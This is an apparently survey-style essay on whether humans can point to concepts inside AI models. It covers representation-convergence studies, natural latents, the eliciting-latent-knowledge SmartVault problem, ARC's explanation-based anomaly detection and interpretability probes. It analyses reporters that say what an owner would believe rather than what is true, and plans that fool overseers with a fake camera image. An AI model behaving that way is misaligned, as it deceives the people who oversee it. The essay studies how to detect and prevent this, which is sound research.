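Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. In their main test, a vision model processed images from Wikipedia and a language model processed the captions. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten images whose activations in the vision model were most similar to the image's, did the same for the caption in the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. A score of 1 means the lists always match, and unrelated models would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 pairs tested.

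Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, but the highest overlap score was only 0.16. They left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more similar to one another.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that different models develop similar representations because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. It also proves convergence for an idealised learner, assuming that every observation captures the underlying event completely. Real images and sentences don't do this. For example, it is unclear how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper also notes that models may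 look alike partly because researchers try to build systems that resemble people.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on images and text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn this shared representation. A text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did.

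*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways that measurements can overstate how similar two models are. Some similarity scores rise with the number of activations in a layer, even when the models have nothing in common. Studies also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions to measure the scores produced by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's capability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but found little evidence that the whole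 arrangement is converging. In reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argued that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the overall trend, so whether the whole arrangement is converging remains an open question.

The most important test for pointing to concepts is whether two models agree on fine detail. Among 1,024 items, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between image and text models. The overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection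 doesn't explain the whole drop. When the lists of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable, so the models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more favourable results. With careful, detailed captions, newer language models that did better on a test of general knowledge also agreed more with vision models ($r = 0.66$). The overlap in nearest neighbours exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But the paper used ten neighbours per item from a set of 1,024, so this too is mainly agreement about broad categories.

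These studies all compare patterns of activation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether a concept taken from one model has the same effect in another. For each word, they found the direction in activation space that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a rotation between two models, and used that rotation to map the directions for other words from one model to the other.

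In one experiment, researchers took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's activations for a photograph of a dog. The vision-language model then answered that the picture showed an elephant. In 92 per cent of tests with two copies of a photograph side by side, changing the activations for one half made the model name the new object only in that half.

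This is good evidence that models share something a pointer could use. The result was weaker for image classifiers that had never processed text. Directions transferred between them and language models had an effect in all 437 pairs, but it was only 20 to 23 per cent as large as the effect of the receiving model's own direction. About two-thirds of the effect also applied to closely related categories. The method defines each direction by the word a model tends to produce, so it doesn't test whether the direction tracks an object's presence when the evidence is misleading.

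### Do models agree with people?

Agreement between models and people is strongest for ordinary objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million judgments from people and two early chatbots about which of three objects was the odd one out. The judgments covered 1,854 objects. The dimensions that best explained the chatbots' choices, such as whether an object was related to animals, closely matched those that best explained people's.

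Abstract concepts give a different result. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models for the properties and situations they associated with 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories (physical experience, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association) and, for each noun, compared the proportion in each category with the proportion in people's answers. The best model's proportions correlated with people's at about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 or so between two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

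When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate words on named dimensions instead, the gap shrank to about 0.1. So the models have much of the relevant information, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do. This supports the existence of the right variable more than it supports the hope that a bare word will pick it out.

The models in this experiment also agreed with one another more than with people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports a similar pattern for emotions, where different language models agree on a representation more than different people do, and draw sharper boundaries. Several models could therefore share a concept of harm that differs from what people mean by the word.

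### Harder examples than a gas

Most worked examples of natural latents are easy. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the literature for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and coins as examples, although the discussion is often about human values. It proposes testing the mathematics on a list of concepts that runs from balls, oranges and an enclosed gas, through dogs in general and one particular dog, to monogamy and consciousness.

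The two conditions are harder to apply to some concepts on this list than to others. They are manageable for "dog" if the parts are large groups of dogs. We can learn little about the range of dogs from one poodle, but we would get nearly the same general picture from either of two groups of a thousand, much as with two batches of flips. For monogamy, it is unclear what the parts should be. They could be two marriages, two societies or two stretches of one couple's life, and each choice might pick out a different variable. For consciousness, people don't agree on any observation that would settle whether it is present, so the redundancy condition is hard to apply.

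One commenter on the essay suggested "chair" as an example. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common physically, but they belong together because one person can sit on each. The concept would still be useful to an AI that predicts what people do in rooms, but might not be to a system that modelled only materials and forces.

### Models that think in other terms

An advanced model might reason in ways that match no human abstraction. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are similar. *An Ontology of Representations* adds that today's models learn about a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories, so their agreement is weak evidence about systems that learn from something else. Murphy and Brostow's results give this some support. The image classifiers they could connect to language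 models had all learned categories that people chose. Vision models without outputs for such categories showed similar patterns of activation, but their directions did not appear to line up in the same way.

The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position, comparing the concepts that models share to the similar shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs. These animals had very different ancestors but look alike because they faced similar pressures. Shared concepts may be as real as that resemblance but still disappear when the architecture or training changes. This view seems to fit the evidence better than either extreme.

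The natural latents theorem partly answers the objection, because it doesn't require Bob to think like Alice. If his model explains what two parts of the world have in common, her natural latent is a function of his variables, however different they are from hers. In a published dialogue about identifying concepts inside models, Daniel C similarly argues that people's concept of a strawberry survives new discoveries about particles, because a new theory has to reproduce the old one's successful predictions. A concept that relies only on what the theories share should survive the change. Alfred Harwood replies that modern physics is a completely different ontology. On this view, people who learn it keep their everyday concepts as an approximation that takes less effort to use for jobs like moving a chair.

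Both can be right. An AI with enough computing power might not need an approximation that saves computation. It could predict the chair's movement without ever computing a variable for "chair". Its model would still contain the information, but pointing to the chair would require a procedure for extracting it, which might be very complicated. The outlook is worse for concepts that minds use to think about themselves. *A Test Suite for Concepts* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's concern that an AI might share none of these with people. It also isn't obvious how either condition of the theorem would apply to them.

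### Concepts only as precise as training required

Even when a model and a person share a concept, the model may represent it only as precisely as its training required. If nothing in the training data depends on the difference between a diamond and a good imitation, the model may have one variable that covers both. Pointing to that variable works while imitations are rare, but it stops working when a search through thousands of plans finds one that saves money by using an imitation.

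This objection has more direct support than the worry about alien concepts, because Koepke and colleagues found that models of different kinds agreed on broad categories but not on detail. Richer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off after 100 to 250 words and a clear gap remained. Models of the same kind did agree on the fine detail, so it wasn't random. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that about 100 dimensions contained most of what language and vision models shared, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

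Further training can make a concept more precise without making it more like the owner's. Suppose the model learns to distinguish mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones. Its old variable might develop into one for mined stones, one for any crystal with the right structure, or one for whatever a jeweller would accept. The labelled examples that identified the old variable may fit all three equally well. The owner could use new examples to select one, but only if she knows that the concept has split and which version she wants.

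## Telling what is true from what a person would believe

Labelled examples are the most obvious way to point to "the diamond is in the room". People look at many cases, record whether the diamond is there, and train a small network to give the same answers from the predictor's activations. But people can label only what they can see or work out, so their labels may fit two concepts equally well: whether the diamond is in the room, and whether a person watching the video would think it is.

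Christiano and colleagues use "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of finding a training method that gets an AI to report what it has inferred, including facts that nobody can check. They use "ontology identification" for the case where the AI predicts with an unfamiliar probabilistic model of the world and the difficulty is matching that model's variables to a person's.

### Two models of one burglary

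The small network, called the reporter, takes the predictor's internal state and a question, and outputs an answer. People train it only on situations they are confident about. For example, they might let a weak AI operate the SmartVault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough to notice. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a much more capable AI operates the vault.

Christiano and colleagues look for ways this could fail by assuming that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network like Wentworth's causal graph, plus the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. Real predictors and people reason in messier ways, but a method meant to work however the predictor reasons must work in this simple case.

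The predictor's net might have variables for the material at every point in the building, the voltage on every wire and the brightness of every pixel. It computes probabilities for all of them to predict the video. The owner's net is much smaller, with variables such as "diamond on the pedestal", "thief in the building" and "camera working". She sees the actions and the video and infers from them what probably happened.

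Suppose a plan lets a thief take the diamond and leave a perfect photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor's net then gives high probability to paper near the lens, empty air above the pedestal and a diamond in a bag outside. Two kinds of reporter could turn this into an answer:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the owner's, like the earlier procedure for locating the diamond, and answers "no".
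- A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and runs a copy of the owner's reasoning on them. The video shows a diamond and nothing in the actions would look suspicious to her, so it answers "yes".

If a human simulator helps choose the vault's actions, the search will favour plans that fool the owner, just as it did when people judged the videos.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What the owner would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
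|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes up a crooked photograph | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hangs a perfect photograph | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A hacker makes the camera show an empty pedestal | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The owner can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters match her labels. The reporters differ only in the last two cases, where she would be wrong. Correct labels therefore don't favor either reporter, and it isn't obvious which one training would find.

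### Harder examples

The owner could try to create examples where she learns the truth but a viewer wouldn't. She could ask someone she trusts to operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label the case with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. A viewer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and says the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets this case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

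Unfortunately, a better human simulator would get it right too, because it could check for all 100 flaws using only ideas that people already have. It would go wrong later, when a more capable AI corrupted the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants might teach the operator such facts so that she could stage harder cases. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always be practical. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors, may learn some things with less computing power than any process people can follow. They imagine a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and compare it with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second model might take much more computing power to train, so a predictor trained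 with a realistic amount could contain information that no assistant was able to teach the operator.

The designers could skip the teaching and search directly for the changes to a person's Bayes net that would most improve her predictions. The resulting net might capture everything the predictor knows, but it might have no variable for "diamond". She would then predict the video extremely well without knowing how to label it.

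### One kind of labelling mistake

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. In training, one person places objects on the pedestal and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Each button press is a label that comes at the end of a chain of causes. A strawberry grows, someone puts it on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, decides it is a strawberry, and presses the button. The designers intend the label to refer to the strawberry, but the AI receives only the button presses.

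Concepts near the end of this chain fit the labels better. If a plastic strawberry fools the labeller during training, "whatever she takes for a strawberry" predicts her label better than "strawberry" does. If she slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, only "whatever makes the button go down" fits. These later concepts also fit the ordinary cases, because real strawberries make her press the button too. Letting the AI run experiments doesn't help, because it would get a positive label for showing her a convincing fake or for pressing the button itself. The problem may also stay hidden until the AI understands its labellers well enough to predict their mistakes.

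A random slip that neither reporter can predict costs both of them the same. A systematic mistake, such as always accepting good plastic strawberries, costs only the direct translator. Suppose that $k$ of $N$ labels contain mistakes that the human simulator reproduces, and that the reporters otherwise do equally well. If training minimises the share of wrong answers plus $\lambda$ times some penalty $R$, it prefers the direct translator only when

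$$\lambda\,(R_{\text{simulator}} - R_{\text{translator}}) > \frac{k}{N}$$

Without a penalty, one such mistake in a billion labels makes the human simulator the better fit, but training can tolerate a few mistakes if it includes a penalty that favours the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from imperfect labels:

- Count an answer as wrong only if a person is confident that some alternative is better. Arbitrary choices in how people answer then no longer favour the human simulator. This works less well for probabilities, because finding the diamond in the room doesn't clearly show that an estimate of 10 per cent was worse than one of 90.
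- Train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. It does no harm if people often become unsure and discard the case, provided enough cases remain.
- Learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough, the error rate only has to be well below 1 in 10,000. But the reporter shouldn't achieve this by reusing the predictor's own model of people, since that could favour the human simulator.
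- Trace which few labels push the reporter hardest towards the human simulator's answers, then check those labels again or throw them out.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats labelling mistakes as a less basic obstacle than Yudkowsky does, because even perfect labels would fit both reporters equally well, the one that says what is true and the one that says what a person would believe. Working on that tie first seems sensible, since any penalty that breaks it also leaves room for some labelling mistakes. But Yudkowsky describes how such a penalty could fail without anyone noticing. Designers might forbid the "strawberry" concept from referring to the labeller, and training might then find a very complicated property of the object that amounts to a model of her reactions.

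### Penalties on the human simulator

A human simulator has to contain the owner's whole way of reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a definition for each of her concepts. A penalty on complexity therefore favours the direct translator when the predictor is small. But the translator's definitions can grow with the predictor's model, while the simulator's size depends only on the owner's model, so the penalty may favour the simulator when the predictor is large.

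Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many neighbours are alive. The people in their example see only the number of living cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They know of one object that has size five and moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells. If the object had a million cells, the translator would need a million-cell pattern, but the rules people use to predict the object's movement would grow much less. With large enough objects, the human simulator becomes the simpler reporter.

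Penalising computation time could favour the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while a human simulator has to reconstruct the burglary from the video. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, answering a question may require looking up so many of them that simulating the owner's reasoning is quicker. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the penalty hopeless, because some kinds of inference are extremely slow, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. For the penalty to work, someone would have to find training cases that are slow for the human simulator but quick for the direct translator. An encrypted message wouldn't help if the predictor couldn't decrypt it either, because the direct translator would have no answer to look up.

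A related penalty discourages a reporter from relying on variables the predictor computes late. It counts all the computation behind the activations the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later tears. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen tears, because that determines what the owner will believe.

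The order can be reversed, though. A careful thief might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. After the tampering, it is possible to predict that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it is possible to predict whether the thief will take it. A bad reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it found either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so. It would often finish before the direct translator, and it would miss any theft.

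Another difference is that a direct translator is tied to one predictor. It might test whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in a different network. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, so designers could penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. But a human simulator can escape this penalty by including a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it detects another one. The description can be short even for an enormous predictor, just as a few laws of physics cover a huge number of atoms.

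Comparing answers across many cases gives designers more evidence. Suppose the vault stops a thief 1 per cent of the time. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the camera's memory, which leads to tampering 49 per cent of the time. The owner can see the repeated access but doesn't know that it matters, so she would put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent. The diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. Each time it does, the human simulator uses her beliefs and treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations.

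Across all cases with this memory pattern, the human simulator reports tampering about 25 per cent of the time, a successful defence about 25 per cent of the time, and both well under 1 per cent of the time. If the two events were independent, both would occur in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time, a successful defence 1 per cent of the time, and both about 0.5 per cent of the time, as independence predicts. A penalty on strange negative correlations would therefore count against the human simulator.

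However, a bad reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them wherever a correlation would look suspicious. To do so, it would need to know which way the owner's beliefs are wrong. If a model only twice the size of the owner's were enough to find that out, this could still take less computation than translating from a predictor a trillion times the size of hers. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight, and think some other consistency check might well give the direct translator a large advantage.

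A penalty that fails for an extreme predictor may work for a real one. In practice, they advise training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as suspect if any reporter flags tampering. This is reasonable as long as nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree just for variety.

### From easy cases to hard ones

There is also a more general argument that a finite set of easy cases can't determine the answers to the hard ones. Suppose a method, given correct labels for the easy cases, is guaranteed to return a reporter that never says "yes, the diamond is there" when it isn't, and that correctly says "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set. The owner could add that case to her examples and run the method again. Because every "yes" so far is correct, the larger set contains no mistakes, so the new reporter must correctly say "yes"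 for yet another case. As long as she can find suitable predictors, the process can't stop until it has covered every case where the answer is "yes", so guaranteeing one new case seems to amount to guaranteeing them all.

This is suspicious because how a concept applies to very unfamiliar cases depends on what people want it for. If a surgical robot rebuilt a pet dog as its own mirror image, molecule by molecule, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A diamond rebuilt the same way would be as good as the original. Labels for ordinary healthy dogs don't show that mirroring a dog is dangerous while turning it around is harmless. A method that stopped before reaching such cases would also need information about which changes matter to people.

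The argument is informal, and its weakest step is the repetition, because improvements can continue forever without reaching every case. For example, a classifier might be able to tell whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology only if the essay has fewer than 100,000 characters. Somebody could improve it by removing one space from the end of a longer essay and trying again. Each round would cover a few more essays that end in spaces, but no number of rounds would cover a long essay that ends in a word. Requiring each round to solve a fixed share of the remaining cases would avoid this problem, but that is a much stronger assumption.

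Perfect safety is also unrealistic. If each round independently had a 99 per cent chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of 100 rounds adding none would be about 37 per cent. Training several reporters and accepting only the answers they agree on would help if they made different mistakes, but they might all make the same ones.

A simpler version of the argument doesn't depend on repetition. Imagine two situations with the same labels for all the easy cases but different right answers to some hard case. A method given only what the two situations share cannot be right in both, so a safe method must refuse to answer. This is logically correct, but it also seems to rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, which networks do routinely. People also learn one another's concepts from a few examples. Both kinds of learning succeed because some ways of extending the examples are more natural than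 others.

The best reply is that the reporter doesn't have to answer everything. A planner can look for plans where the diamond is clearly still in the vault, and reject any plan that gets "no" or "unclear". The theft behind the photograph should get a clear "no". But unclear cases can be hard to recognise. Someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would call the mirrored dog healthy without hesitation.

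So the argument shows that examples need to be supplemented, not that pointing with them is impossible. The predictor contributes a great deal because it can learn from unlabelled video where the diamond goes, but it doesn't establish that people meant the diamond rather than their own future belief about it. That has to come from a further assumption about which variables human concepts pick out, such as a preference for natural latents or one of the penalties.

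### Looking for the usual cause

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. The Alignment Research Center has since moved away from the approaches in the report it published by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, according to a summary of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

The Alignment Research Center's next idea was to identify a concept as the usual cause of a pattern in the data. *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who watch the grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor detects a living cell in 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would detect a cell exactly 100 steps after A in 0.0001 per cent of steps, but this happens in 0.01 per cent. The scientists suspect that some object travels from A to B,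 and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like.

The method is to train a model that reproduces the pattern, then search inside it for an explanation. In this example, the model simulates the grid, and the explanation is that a glider, a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, sometimes appears by chance and meets nothing in its way. To check a new case, an algorithm tests whether those events happened in the model's simulation. To guard against fakes, it also tests other explanations that account for at least, say, 99.9 per cent of the correlation in the training data, and flags the case as possibly not a glider if any of them fails to cover it.

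For the vault, the pattern might be that when the camera shows a diamond now, it also shows one an hour later and a scale gives a steady reading. The usual cause is that the diamond stays where it is. A thief could produce the same readings with a photograph and a weight, but an explanation that never mentioned photographs would still account for almost all of the training data, so the algorithm would flag the theft. This avoids the contest between the two reporters, because nobody trains anything to imitate a person's answers. It depends on successful fakes being very rare in the training data, since common fakes would become part of the usual explanation.

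Surprisingly, the method would not count an atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry as a strawberry, because the copy's colour, seeds and flavour occur together for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center came to think this was the right result. By the same reasoning, an AI asked to move someone across town would not fulfil the request by killing them and building a perfect copy at the destination.

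Other boundaries are a problem. If a rare structure in the grid began producing gliders, the algorithm might flag them all because of their unusual origin. The scientists would then have a detector of unusual events, not of gliders. A worse problem is that every new case has some property that was rare in training. An explanation could exclude cases with that property and still account for nearly all the training data, but it wouldn't cover the new case. The algorithm would then flag everything. The center hoped to rule out restrictions that the explanation doesn't need, but it hadn't shown that this could be done.

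By 2026 the Alignment Research Center's research had become more mathematical. Its posts describe an agenda shaped by the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture about estimating a model's average behaviour. A summary of *Competing with sampling* says roughly that, for any computing budget, some method that uses the model's structure should do at least as well as running the model on random inputs, provided the method receives enough advice about that structure. This could matter most for rare disasters. If a model fails badly on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure.

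Such a method's explanations might be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible to people. That suits the aim of pointing to a concept without understanding how the model represents it, but people would have to rely more on the algorithm that handles the explanations. The center's methods so far apply to relatively simple problems, such as averages of random products. It has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for small networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything and so contain no concept of a diamond.

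People disagree about whether this will lead back to the original problem. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's returning executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" and plans to use explanations of a network's behaviour to detect and correct misalignment. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that would improve and test the assumptions behind existing ways of analysing networks.

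*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more specific objection. An explanation of limited size would have to include any hidden scheming, even if the scheming contributed nothing to the model's performance, but leave out everything else that contributed nothing. The critic saw no reliable way to make that choice. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most of these questions than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

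## Testing whether a readout is the model's own concept

Suppose researchers fit a readout to the predictor's activations, and it indicates that the diamond is in the room. This result may come from a variable the predictor uses to track the diamond, or from the readout itself, if it is flexible enough to fit the labels using almost any set of numbers. Researchers can test for this in existing networks, and the results depend heavily on how they look for the concept.

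### Four ways to locate a concept

A linear probe will use any activations that help it separate its labelled examples.

Difference of means is simpler. Researchers average the activations over cases where the concept is present, do the same for cases where it is absent, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{present}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{absent}} h_j$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of cases in the two groups. The result $d$ is a concept direction, and the readout for new activations $h$ is $d \cdot h$. If the activations average (3, 1) with a diamond and (1, 1) without one, then $d = (2, 0)$ and the readout ignores the second number. The method picks up every difference between the groups, so if all the diamond pictures show daylight, $d$ partly represents daylight.

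Researchers build a sparse feature dictionary without labels, by training a small network to rebuild each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training rewards only accurate rebuilding, whether or not the directions mean anything to people. A person or another model then names each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The usual check is whether the name predicts when the direction will be active, but a name can pass this check even if it describes something that only tends to accompany the concept.

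Causal alignment search starts from a guess about how the network solves a task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The guess is that the network has a variable for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The search learns a reversible transformation of the activations, so that one part of the result acts as this variable. To test it, researchers run the network on this sentence but replace that part with its value from a sentence where the first person named is the giver. The network should then answer "Kristi". The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

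### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe shows that information is present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a language model to each keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the copy was answering an unrelated request. Bersia and Gaintseva warn that the probes may only have recognised which copy produced the activations, because the training and test data included examples from the same copies.

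Changing the activations is a better test of whether the model uses the information. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original model, but the new answer came from the original. This is good evidence that the model used something like "Texas" to produce the answer "Austin".

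Even a variable that the model uses may be the wrong one. The SmartVault's predictor might track whether the owner believes the diamond is safe, because that determines whether she calls the police. Editing this variable would change the predicted video, so the variable would pass the test, but it is what a human simulator reports. Similarly, a language model continuing a ghost story has to represent a ghost in the attic, and this representation affects the next sentence even though it isn't the model's view of the real world.

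### Why some mapping nearly always fits

Logic gives a more general reason to distrust a readout that fits its labels. A sentence in logic is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each of its words. Truth under some interpretation is a weak requirement, because any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true.

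Training a reporter on the owner's answers is effectively a search for such an interpretation, in which words refer to parts of the predictor's network. The intended interpretation connects "diamond" to the predictor's variable for the diamond. But a large network has so many parts that a scrambled interpretation might connect "diamond" to a variable for eggs and still make every answer true, along with anything that follows logically from those answers. Speakers of either language can correct a translator between two human languages, whereas here all the corrections come from the owner.

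More labels rule out many scrambled interpretations, but not a reporter that works out what the owner would say about each case and then chooses an interpretation that makes her answer true. This reporter translates from the network every time, but its answers are the same as a human simulator's.

Even linear probes have this freedom when there are few examples. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 examples, unless the examples happen to line up in some special way.

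Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result for causal alignment search. If the transformation can be as complicated as necessary, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
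- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the network's layers in the right order.
- The network already does the task correctly.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough transformation can recover the input and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm. Researchers would then credit the network with a computation that the transformation performed.

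This also happened in practice, even without the fifth condition. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the sentences about givers and receivers. Only the larger models learned the task. Yet with a complicated transformation, the search scored 100 per cent even on untrained models of every size, whose parameters were still random. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

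Researchers who allow only linear transformations miss concepts that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any transformation, they learn nothing from a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Ways to rule out a false match

One reply is to allow only simple readouts. This worked fairly well in the experiment above, since simple transformations matched the network only after training. A practical test would be to report scores at several levels of complexity and compare each with the score on a random network of the same design. But a strict limit on complexity would miss the right variable if the network stores "diamond" in a complicated way.

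Causal interventions are a second safeguard. They are more convincing if researchers fix the direction first and then show that intervening on it changes the model's behaviour on a different task. If researchers instead adjust the transformation until the interventions succeed, as in causal alignment search, Sutter and colleagues' result applies.

The third reply is that a false match should fail on new cases. This is a good reply to the theorem, because the proof relies on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs and doesn't show that anyone could learn the transformation from limited data. However, the perfect scores on random networks came from test sentences that the search had not trained on, so new cases of the same kind were not enough to expose the false match.

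The vault's owner can't label the most useful new cases, which are those where the candidate concepts disagree. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers they know and withhold those answers from the method.

### Finding truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to find a direction for truth without labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe how the method, contrast-consistent search, works. Each question appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. They then train a probe to give confident,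 opposite answers to the two versions. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of truth it assigns to them, the loss for each question is

$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

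The method did better across ten datasets than simply asking the model, but its loss doesn't refer to truth. A probe would have zero loss if it answered "true" to the "Yes" version of every question that mentions a banana and "false" to the "No" version, and did the reverse for all other questions. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed that this is a problem in practice. When the prompt described a character's opinion, the probe could learn whether a statement agreed with the character instead of whether it was true.

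In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues studied models trained to make mistakes in marked contexts. In those contexts, the model's answer differs from the true answer by design, so researchers can check which of the two a probe recovers.

Later work made unsupervised methods much more accurate. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which looks for a set of labels that support one another. It gives each set the score

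$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

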